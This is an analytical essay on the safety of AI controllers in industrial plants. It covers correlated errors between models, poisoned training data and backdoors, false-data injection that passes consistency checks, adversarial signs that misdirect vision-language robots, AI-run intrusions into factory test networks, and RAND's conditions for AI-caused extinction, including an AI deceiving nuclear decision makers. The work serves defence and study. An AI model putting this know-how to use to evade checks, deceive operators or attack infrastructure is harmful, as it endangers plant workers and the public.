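For plants that run copies of one AI model, $\beta$ depends on how often the same unusual input reaches several sites. For example, a heat wave could warm the rivers that supply cooling water to 50 plants. If the controller responds dangerously in one decision out of ten when the coolant is unusually warm, as in the earlier example, about five plants would get a dangerous command each time the controllers acted, even if the controllers never communicated.

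### Correlated errors in AI models

Different models often make the same mistakes, so an owner who buys from several developers as a precaution may still have systems that fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33 per cent. In a second set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

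Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often in their errors. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company, design and size. As models improve, they may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them. Kim and colleagues found that shared errors also make models worse at checking each other. A model that grades another model's answers will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

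These percentages cannot be used as $\beta$ because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and the chance of a double failure also depends on how often both are wrong. Comparing the percentages with random choice also exaggerates how connected the models are, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even independent models would tend to choose those. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes.

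The difficulty of the task explains part of the disagreement. Let $f$ be the chance that a controller fails in a given emergency, and suppose that two separately built controllers find the same emergencies hard. If $p$ is the average of $f$, the chance that both fail is

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Suppose 2 per cent of emergencies are hard, and each controller fails in half of those, independently of the other, and in no others. Each controller then fails in 1 per cent of all emergencies, but both fail together in 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all emergencies. An analyst will therefore find the failures strongly correlated unless the analysis adjusts for difficulty. With or without that adjustment, the plant's owner has to plan for both controllers failing in 0.5 per cent of emergencies.

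Software engineers found this problem long before language models existed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without contacting each other. Many of the versions that failed did so on the same inputs, significantly more often than chance would predict. People with similar training tend to misread a specification in similar ways, and an ambiguous specification misleads them all. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents using 23 models and also found substantial shared failures.

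Some evidence suggests that this affects groups of AI systems acting together. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), failures were more strongly correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. The paper has not yet tested how the effect changes with more models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends comparing the models' behaviour directly.

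None of these studies tested small networks that control valves. Two suppliers who train their networks on data from different plants might produce quite different controllers. But if both use a simulator that omits leaking seals, neither controller will have learned to handle a leak.

### Scenarios of interacting AI

Recent papers describe much larger failures of interacting AI systems, but mostly as scenarios. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine a power grid with AI agents at every level, from household appliances to trade between countries. In one scenario, a favourable weather forecast leads some trading agents to buy electricity, which raises the price. Other agents copy the purchases and push the price higher until it suddenly collapses. Darius and colleagues warn that individually safe agents may form an unsafe system, and cite experiments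 in which groups of language models behaved in ways that researchers could not predict by adding up the models' individual behaviour. These experiments support the general warning, but the grid scenario rests on an assumption about how widely AI agents will be used in the near future.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) expect shared models and fast automated decisions to create new ways for failures to spread. *SoK*, their review of AI security in critical infrastructure, also says that "empirical evidence remains sparse", and that the number of sources on a danger reflects how much people have written about it, not how often it occurs.

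The grid cases are much stronger evidence that failures can spread through a shared physical process, but they involve automation without AI. The studies of correlated errors do test AI, but only on questions, software and simulated markets. The San Francisco taxi case combines AI with a physical common cause, but the result was a traffic jam. Together, the grid cases and the error studies make it reasonable to infer that an AI failure could spread from plant to plant through shared equipment, but no large-scale example has been documented so far.

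### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some failures of this kind are unavoidable. He developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In his theory, serious accidents will eventually happen, however careful people are, in any system with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another quickly, with little slack. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. Safety devices may not help, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

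Perrow's best-known critics studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They attributed this record to training, backup staff and constant attention to small errors. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow's terms are too vague to measure and that his theory fits very few accidents. Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island had more to do with managers who failed to learn from warnings than with complexity and tight coupling. Perrow himself did not count Bhopal as a normal accident.

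The grid cases give some support to each side. The British rail lock and the automatic disconnection of customers were safety devices with unexpected effects, and the Iberian blackout was a new kind of failure for Europe. But these failures were preventable in principle. German engineers found the 50.2-hertz problem before it caused a blackout, the British industry was already replacing the sensitive generator settings in 2019, and ENTSO-E says that the technology for its recommended changes already exists.

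Prevention can still be slow. NERC warned in January 2025 about data centres disconnecting from the grid at the same time, and the largest such event in PJM's history came 18 months later. Enforceable requirements for data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances are not due until 2027. Even if accidents are not inevitable, owners can install equipment faster than the people responsible for the whole system can correct its settings.

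### Diversity, staggered settings and islanding

Engineers have several ways to stop controllers from failing together, though each has a drawback. One way is to combine different kinds of systems. A plant can pair an AI controller with a conventional one, or use protection layers that work on different principles, such as an electrical trip and a spring-loaded valve. These are less likely to share a fault than two neural networks. The case of the British trains suggests that a mixture helps even if nobody planned it.

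However, using different controllers makes testing harder. If a company divides a hundred reactors evenly among three controllers, each one needs more than a year to collect 300,000 hours of operation, while a single controller running all hundred would need 125 days. Installing each new version at a few plants first also keeps a faulty update from reaching every plant on the same day, and it is cheaper because the company needs only one version in the long run.

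Staggered settings let the company keep identical equipment. If solar inverters disconnect at different frequencies, the first few to disconnect reduce the surplus power, the frequency stops rising, and the rest can stay connected. Controllers on a shared water main can act in turn for the same reason. Staggering also helps after a failure, and NERC advises grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. However, some devices have to tolerate abnormal conditions for longer than their makers might like.

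Islanding means dividing a system into parts that can run separately, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. The loss of the power lines to France and Morocco had this effect in April 2025, but it did not prevent a blackout in Spain and Portugal. A part that separates also can no longer get help from its neighbours.

The same choice arises for the reactors with the shared cooling water. Suppose each of three pumps is out of order 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If each reactor has its own main and its own pump, at least one reactor is without cooling about 3 per cent of the time, and all three are without it 0.0001 per cent of the time. If the pumps feed one main and any two of them are enough, cooling fails about 0.03 per cent of the time, but always at all three reactors together. The shared main therefore makes a loss of cooling about 100 times rarer,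 but a simultaneous loss at all three reactors about 300 times more likely.

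## Hostile inputs to an isolated system

Separate mains and pumps keep a fault in one reactor from spreading to the others, but they do not protect a reactor from sabotage. According to Premise 3, hostile instructions cannot reach an isolated controller. But the controller still has to read a thermometer, and anyone who can change the reading can influence the controller without a network connection. If someone packs ice around the probe, the controller may close the coolant valve because it reads 65 °C when the vessel is at 85 °C.

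A hostile input is data or a physical signal that someone arranges in order to make a system act wrongly. Test results are a poor guide to its effects. The failure rate that engineers estimate from tests is an average over the conditions the controller normally meets, but an attacker can pick the worst condition available. If $A$ is the set of readings the attacker can produce, and $f_\theta(o)$ is again the chance that the controller responds dangerously to reading $o$, the failure rate under attack can be as high as

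$$F_{\text{attack}} = \max_{o \in A} f_\theta(o).$$

The controller in the earlier example failed about twice in a million test decisions, but once in ten when the coolant was unusually warm. If an attacker can warm the coolant, only the second rate matters. Isolation helps by making $A$ smaller, because an attacker with no network access has to reach the equipment, its suppliers or its surroundings.

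There are four main routes, listed here in the order in which they act.

| Route | Example at a plant | What isolation stops | What an input filter stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Doctored records among those the network learns from | Nothing, because training comes before installation | Triggers that contain an abnormal reading |
| Software and model updates | A tampered model on a technician's memory stick | Remote installation | Nothing, if the update replaces the filter too |
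| Sensor signals | A false temperature | Signals that arrive over an outside network | Readings that are impossible or out of range |
| Text and objects in view of a camera | A written sign beside a robot | Nothing, because anyone nearby can hold up a sign | Some suspicious wording |

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can compromise a controller before the plant buys it by poisoning the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model a fault. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so that the model behaves normally in tests.

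Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to implant a hidden fault in a language model, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

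Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, so 0.1 per cent would have been about 155,000 documents of the length used here. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training data.

Gibberish is easy to notice and mostly harmless, but the researchers found the same pattern with a more dangerous fault. During fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

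Fixed weights may help preserve such a fault. In a further experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, and a fixed model gets no such training. Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find the fault. Suppose the trigger at the reactor is one of the $10^{10}$ combinations of ten instrument readings counted earlier. A simulator that tries 1.2 million combinations at random has about a 0.012 per cent chance of hitting it. A range check would also miss it if each reading were normal by itself.

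None of these models controlled equipment, and a small industrial controller should be harder to poison. Language models learn from the public web, where anyone can post a document, but a reactor controller learns from a simulator or the plant's own records, which an attacker would first have to break into. But if one supplier trains the controllers for many plants, a single break-in could affect them all.

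### Updates and Stuxnet

A technician who installs new software at an isolated plant can also carry in a malicious program on the same memory stick. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Neither Stuxnet nor the plant's controllers used AI.

The equipment at Natanz had no internet connection. The Stuxnet program, which security researchers discovered in 2010, probably entered on removable drives or contractors' computers. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. According to an often-repeated estimate, about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges had to be replaced. There were no known deaths.

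The operators at Natanz could have stopped the machines, but their screens showed normal readings. Supervised autonomy has the same weakness if the person watching an AI controller gets all their information through equipment that an attacker has altered.

Isolation made the Stuxnet attack much harder. The attackers could not rely on steering the program from outside, so they had to write it to recognise the right equipment and act by itself, which took detailed knowledge of the plant. Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere, but it caused no known damage to machinery there because it acted only where it found the configuration it was written to target.

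AI has since become a possible source of faulty updates because developers use it to write software. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a report by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, calls AI models the first link in the software supply chain. The firm tested four Chinese models and one American model, and claims that some models write weaker code for some users. If so, a supplier could unknowingly put a flaw into a plant's software. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the report's stronger claims were not fully supported.

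### False readings that agree with each other

An attacker who cannot change the software can try to feed it misleading inputs. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier experiments on self-driving vehicles. Researchers have misled lane-detection software with dirty-looking patterns on the road, inserted false points into data from lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and made 3D-printed objects that vehicles misperceive. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes fake sensor readings generated by a machine-learning model as a possible weapon against industrial control systems.

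Engineers commonly guard against faulty sensors by checking whether the readings agree. Suppose a water main supplies the cooling jackets of reactors A and B. A normally gets 60 litres a minute and B gets 40, so the meter on the main reads 100. A blockage then cuts B's flow to 10, and the flow in the main drops to 70. If an attacker makes B's meter keep reading 40, the jacket meters add up to 100 while the main's meter reads 70, and the check raises an alarm. But if the attacker also makes the main's meter read 100, the readings agree again. The check only compares the readings with each other, so it cannot detect false readings that are consistent.

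Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved this for a standard method of monitoring grids. The grid's computers collect many meter readings $z$ and estimate the state $x$, meaning the voltages across the network, that would best explain them. In a simplified form, the two are related by

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $H$ describes how the grid is connected and $e$ is measurement noise. The computer finds the best estimate $\hat x$ and then checks how much of the data it fails to explain:

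$$\lVert z - H\hat x \rVert \le \tau.$$

If the left-hand side exceeds the threshold $\tau$, at least one reading is probably wrong. Now suppose that false data shift the readings exactly as a real change $c$ in the grid would. The estimate then moves to $\hat x + c$, and the unexplained part is

$$z + Hc - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x,$$

the same as before. The check passes, however large $c$ is.

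To do this, an attacker needs to know a good deal about the grid and control the right meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter used mathematical models of standard test grids, so their result shows a limit of the check but not how easily someone could exploit it on a real grid. The same mathematics suggests that the operator can defend the grid by protecting enough meters to determine its whole state, because any consistent falsehood would then have to change at least one protected reading. For the water main, protecting B's meter rules out the falsehood about B, and protecting any two of the three meters rules out every consistent falsehood.

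Isolation is more useful at the reactor than on the grid. The reactor's sensor cables can stay inside one building, where an attacker would need physical access, but a grid's readings have to travel long distances to a control centre.

### Signs that misdirect robots and vehicles

Some newer robots and drones use vision-language models, which take in both images and text and can describe a scene or decide what to do in it. A written sign can act as an instruction to these machines. Burbano and colleagues tested this with signs that a computer search had selected and refined. The attacker in their experiments could not touch the vehicle, break into its computers or see the model's weights, but could query the model in advance and knew its task.

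| Task | Where it was tested | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking an object from a drone | Simulation | 95.5% |
| Making driving decisions | Simulation | 81.8% |
| Choosing where to land a drone in an emergency | Simulation | 72.8% |
| Controlling a small robotic vehicle | Real machine | At least 87% |

The success rates measure how often the model gave the output that the attacker wanted, not how often a vehicle would crash. They also depend on the search for an effective sign. When the researchers held up a sign telling the driving model to go on, it correctly stopped for pedestrians, but it proceeded when the same word appeared on a differently designed sign. An unprepared attacker would therefore probably succeed less often, but one with time to prepare could reuse a successful sign, since the signs also worked on scenes that the search had not covered.

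*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tests whether a planner for a team of simulated robots obeys text on counter notices and appliance labels. The planner could not read text from images, so the researchers added the words directly to the list of things the robots had observed. The test therefore does not show whether robots would read such text correctly through a camera in a real room.

A vision-language model is vulnerable to signs partly because it receives instructions and observations in the same form. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) attributes such attacks to language models' inability to distinguish reliably between data and instructions. A better camera would not help, because the mistake is to let the sign control the robot. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that the sensor may work perfectly and the robot may read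 the sign correctly.

A filter for malicious wording cannot solve this problem, because an attacker can use innocent wording. A thief could put up the same "Road closed" sign as a repair crew, and a delivery vehicle that ignored all such signs would be dangerous. The survey argues that a robot needs rules limiting how text in its surroundings can change its behavior. For example, a sign might be allowed to change a vehicle's route, but never its speed limit or safety rules.

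Burbano and colleagues note that their attacks do not work on simpler vision networks that cannot understand language. The reactor controller, which reads only a few numbers, is safe from written signs for the same reason. A narrow model gives an attacker fewer ways to influence it, which protects it from signs better than isolation does.

### Attacks by other AI systems

A plant's owner can restrict the plant's own AI, but not an attacker's. If the valve accepts commands over the plant's network, an attacker's AI that gets onto the network could operate the valve directly, without deceiving the reactor's controller.

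Booz Allen tested this possibility in a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, and published the results on 6 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, the isolated test network imitated a factory and had hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. InfoCom, a Greek trade publication, adds in *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) that the firm used two advanced models but did not name them. The models received general directions and the boundaries of the network, but no technical documents about the equipment.

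The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen set. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's perimeter to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved it. A person had to approve each exploit and each action with a physical effect, so the tests do not show what the models would have done alone.

The models mostly used the devices' own commands and default passwords, as a skilled engineer could have done. Help Net Security reports that a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or blocked some actions. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local-control setting prevented the motor from being started remotely. But the models often found another method or route.

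They also found a gateway with trusted connections to 14 industrial devices, and one model recognised that an intruder there could both command the equipment and falsify what operators saw on their screens, as Stuxnet did. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece, points out that the model inferred this ability and did not show false measurements to a real operator. It also notes that Booz Allen chose the objectives and the test environment, and that other researchers would need to repeat the tests to establish how widely the results apply.

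Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* promotes the firm's industrial security services and the Chantilly laboratory together. A month before publishing the tests, Booz Allen (2026) announced another report on AI attackers alongside a new product for countering them. The firm called the industrial findings preliminary, and some of its other results are less alarming. In an earlier Booz Allen test, all nine frontier models scored zero when they had to deal with a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*.

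That weakness may already be fading. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated office network with strong defences in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the successful models devised new techniques. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, the network contained no industrial equipment, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders responded to the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

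AI models are still better at producing a workable plan for attacking an industrial plant than at getting every step right. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about water, power and other industrial systems and asked them for attack plans. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best models produced workable plans about nine times in ten, though models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. By a stricter measure, those three fully succeeded only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent of the time, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi*.

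Real attacks provide some evidence too. In May 2026, the security company Dragos described an intruder who had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to attack several Mexican government organisations. The intruder identified a water utility's management system as a possible route to its equipment, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls. Help Net Security mentions other recent attacks that caused flooding or loss of pressure at water utilities in at least seven US states and shut a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed these to AI.

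The laboratory attacks all relied on a network path to the target, so they give as much reason to isolate a plant physically as to doubt filters and firewalls. AI could still help an attacker prepare for a plant with no such path, which took demanding technical work in the case of Stuxnet. How much it would help is unknown, because none of these tests covered an attack that had to enter on a memory stick and then run without further instructions.

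### Defences against hostile inputs

Someone defending the isolated reactor could assume that some hostile inputs will get through and try to make them harmless. Several defences do this without requiring the AI to recognise an attack.

One is to measure the same thing in physically different ways. In the water main example, an attacker kept two flow meters in agreement while reactor B received only a quarter of its water. If the jacket still removes heat from B at the same rate, the water warms by about four times as much, perhaps 40 degrees instead of 10. A thermometer at the jacket's outlet would expose the false flow readings. The attacker would have to falsify that thermometer too, in step with the meters, which is much harder if it has its own cable and display. Adding a third flow meter of the same make on the same cable would help much less.

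Owners can require digital signatures on updates. The developer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the finished file, and the plant's equipment uses a matching public key to check it. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the check fails and the equipment does not install it. This would stop someone from replacing the model on the technician's memory stick, but not from poisoning the training data, because the developer would sign the poisoned model without knowing anything was wrong.

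Attackers have also got around signatures in ordinary software. Stuxnet's makers signed parts of it with keys apparently stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code before SolarWinds signed its product, and up to 18,000 customers installed the result as a genuine update. The owner therefore still has to test each signed version and introduce it at one plant before the others.

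Hard limits on commands are useful because they work whatever the controller reads. The reactor's heat balance shows what a well-chosen limit can achieve. Suppose that a mechanical stop keeps the coolant valve from closing beyond a minimum opening $u_{\min}$, which the engineers choose so that

$$Q_{\text{cooling}}(95\,^{\circ}\text{C},\,u_{\min}) \ge Q_{\text{reaction}}(95\,^{\circ}\text{C}).$$

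When the vessel reaches 95 °C, the coolant removes heat at least as fast as the reaction produces it, so the temperature cannot rise further. A false reading, poisoned model or hostile instruction therefore cannot overheat the vessel by closing the valve. Repeated commands cannot get past this limit, as they could with the limit on each movement of the 737 MAX's stabiliser.

The stop wastes coolant when the reaction is slow and may make some batches too cold. The guarantee fails if the coolant pipe clogs or somebody doubles the amount of chemicals in the vessel. Like the temperature trip, the stop suits only processes that have a safe state.

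The trip covers some of what the stop misses. It has its own probe, so ice around the controller's thermometer doesn't affect it. The trip should also be a device too simple to reprogram remotely, such as a plain switch or a spring-loaded valve, which has no program to alter. In 2017, attackers got into the programmable safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, and people discovered the attack after the safety system shut the plant down.

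Recovery also matters, because repairs take longer than attacks. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, which supplies power equipment, writes in POWER, a trade magazine, that AI can find and exploit weaknesses within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover and recover from an intrusion. He recommends regularly saving known-safe versions of a system that staff can restore. Booz Allen also recommends keeping tested backups of controller programs and practicing how to restore them.

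Few companies seem to be well prepared. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey in which just over a third of respondents had controls to protect their AI against manipulation, hostile inputs or tampering through suppliers. Only 7.6 per cent were very confident in such controls because they had tested them. Only 11.9 per cent had formally worked out which AI decisions might directly affect machinery, safety equipment or continued operation, and an owner who has not done this cannot know which valves need a stop. Security vendors sponsored the survey, so they stood to gain from worrying results.

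## Whether a physical catastrophe could become an existential one

A company that never works out which valves need a stop could have an accident that kills thousands of people. According to the argument, the harm would still be local and recoverable. Bhopal and Banqiao were enormous local accidents, but India and China recovered. An existential catastrophe would have to kill everyone, or leave the survivors permanently unable to rebuild or govern themselves.

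### From accident to existential catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki, who distinguish extinction from permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment, also set out the steps that could lead there. After a severe accident, three more things have to happen:

- Spread: the harm reaches far beyond the place where it began.
- Failure of intervention: nobody stops it in time.
- Failure of recovery: the survivors, if there are any, cannot restore what they need for a viable future. They would not have to bring back today's institutions or technology.

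If $A$ is the accident and $S$, $I$ and $R$ are the three steps, the chance of going all the way is

$$P(A)\;P(S\mid A)\;P(I\mid A,S)\;P(R\mid A,S,I).$$

If each of the last three factors were one in ten, one severe accident in 1,000 would become existential. These figures are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimate. The factors also affect each other. A disaster that has crossed a continent has probably cut off the electricity and telephones that people need to stop it, so intervention is more likely to fail than after a local accident.

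The harm at Bhopal was limited because the tank held only 40 tonnes and the gas thinned out as it drifted. A disaster can go further if it sustains itself, as when a virus multiplies in the people it infects or one country's missile launch provokes another's. This is a problem for Premise 1, that the equipment a system controls limits the harm it can do directly. An AI that controlled only the ventilation of a virus laboratory could start an outbreak with one wrong command. Even if only a tiny amount escaped, infected people would spread the virus without further commands from the AI.

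Few writers go through these steps. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that most accounts of extinction through AI are vague and don't trace a concrete path from present systems to the final harm. Many people give probabilities instead. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Such estimates are hard to compare because some cover only extinction and others include collapse or loss of control.

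### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains the team's approach in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

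The team examined three means of extinction. The conclusions in the table come from the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, and the numbers come from Vermeer.

| Means | Numbers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads, too few to irradiate all usable farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
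| Pathogens | A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive | The team could not rule out extinction |
| Geoengineering | A few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of 8 billion people to leave only 4,000 alive. But the survivors' location matters too. If one person in 10,000 survives everywhere, a town of 20,000 people has two survivors, who may never find anyone else. People on a few islands that the disease never reaches would have a much better chance of reviving the species. Vermeer's team therefore concluded that an AI using pathogens would also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

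The report allows for combinations of catastrophes. If nuclear strikes followed a pandemic, the disease would not need to be as deadly, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

It would be difficult for a single isolated system to cause extinction, for example by using greenhouse gases. A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of such a gas a year would need 30,000 years to make 300 million tonnes. A thousand plants of that size could make that much in 30 years, but somebody would have to coordinate them and hide the purpose from inspectors. A controller that runs one plant and communicates with nobody cannot do this.

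Vermeer writes that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This supports the argument's conclusion, since an AI that moves a coolant valve aims only to control the temperature. But the team studied only extinction, one of the three existential endpoints, and deliberately set aside societal collapse.

### The four conditions

RAND researchers identified four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any one of them. The restrictions discussed so far affect whether an AI could have some of these.

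| What the AI would need | Effect of preventing self-modification | Effect of restricting communication |
|---|---|---|
| An aim of extinction | Prevents the AI from acquiring the aim in service, but not from having it when training ends | Keeps out people who might give it the aim remotely |
| Control of key physical systems | Little | Limits the AI to the equipment its owner connects |
| Survival without human maintainers | Little, unless the AI could have learned the necessary skills in service | Cuts the AI off from the power stations, factories and robots it would need |
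| The ability to persuade or deceive people | Little | Closes most channels, though operators still read its reports |

Restricting communication is clearly more useful than preventing self-modification. An AI confined to one reactor cannot command missile bases or run the world's power stations, and it can deceive only the few people who read its alarms. It therefore fails at least two of RAND's conditions, even if its training went badly wrong.

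Neither restriction limits what an AI system's owners intend to do with it, so the protection is weaker if they connect dangerous equipment on purpose or if people supply what the AI lacks. A government or terrorist group could have the aim and do the deceiving itself, and use the AI only to operate machinery. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) notes that in RAND's account of a biological attack, people still oversee the attack and carry it out.

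### Criticism of the RAND study

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that an AI could take control without killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI had that kind of control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as necessary.

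The percentage makes conquest look easier than it was. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of the country. The occupation ended after five years because Germany had enemies elsewhere, but in the case the critics have in mind, an AI controls the whole world and nobody outside is left to help.

The objection is a good criticism of RAND's choice of question, because permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if everybody lives, but it applies less to a confined system. The German army could threaten a second city, receive the Dutch surrender and occupy the country, whereas a controller that can send only valve positions and ten alarm codes cannot make a threat that anyone would understand, let alone govern a population that surrendered. The critics' other suggestions, such as manipulating the media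 or hacking banks to pay human helpers, also require free communication.

The critics also say that RAND had no reason to assume a very advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. One reader replied that even a rogue AI has a limited set of tools, and that the critics should name a strategy RAND had missed. RAND cannot rule out a method that nobody has thought of, but this matters less for a confined AI. It would have to carry out any plan with the equipment it controls, and the owner can list that equipment.

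The critics say the full report is also more worrying than Vermeer's summary. It treats two nuclear dangers as serious: the deception of people who can order a launch and unauthorised control of the weapons. They say the report's only reason for not calling these dangers existential is that humanity would probably survive a nuclear winter.

### Authority over nuclear weapons

An AI with authority to launch nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe with a single output. It would not need to modify itself, and it would need to communicate only by receiving sensor readings and sending a launch order.

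No country is known to have given an AI this authority. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. RAND added that this could change if governments bring AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI gains unauthorised access. The RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, also describes how an AI could mislead decision makers with political messages or false technical data.

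Restricting communication would largely prevent unauthorised access and political disinformation. It would not prevent a government from deliberately installing the AI, or the AI from producing false technical data by mistake if its approved job is to interpret the warning sensors.

A Soviet early-warning system made such a mistake just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when it reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The system was ordinary automation, not AI. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction, because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles and ground radar had not confirmed any. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

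Petrov could not launch anything himself. He reported to superiors, who would have had to decide how to respond. Historians disagree about how close the incident came to war. In the terms used for the reactor, the warning system was advisory and had no physical authority.

A short calculation suggests why that mattered. Suppose that such a system gives a false alarm once in ten years, that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, and that the system detects every real attack. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

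$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 1\%.$$

A controller that launched at every alarm would start a war by mistake about once a decade. If it waited for confirmation from a radar that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, and the two errors were independent, the mistake would happen about once in 10,000 years. But waiting would leave leaders less time to respond, because radar detects a missile later in its flight than satellites do. A government that fears losing its weapons in a first strike might decide not to wait.

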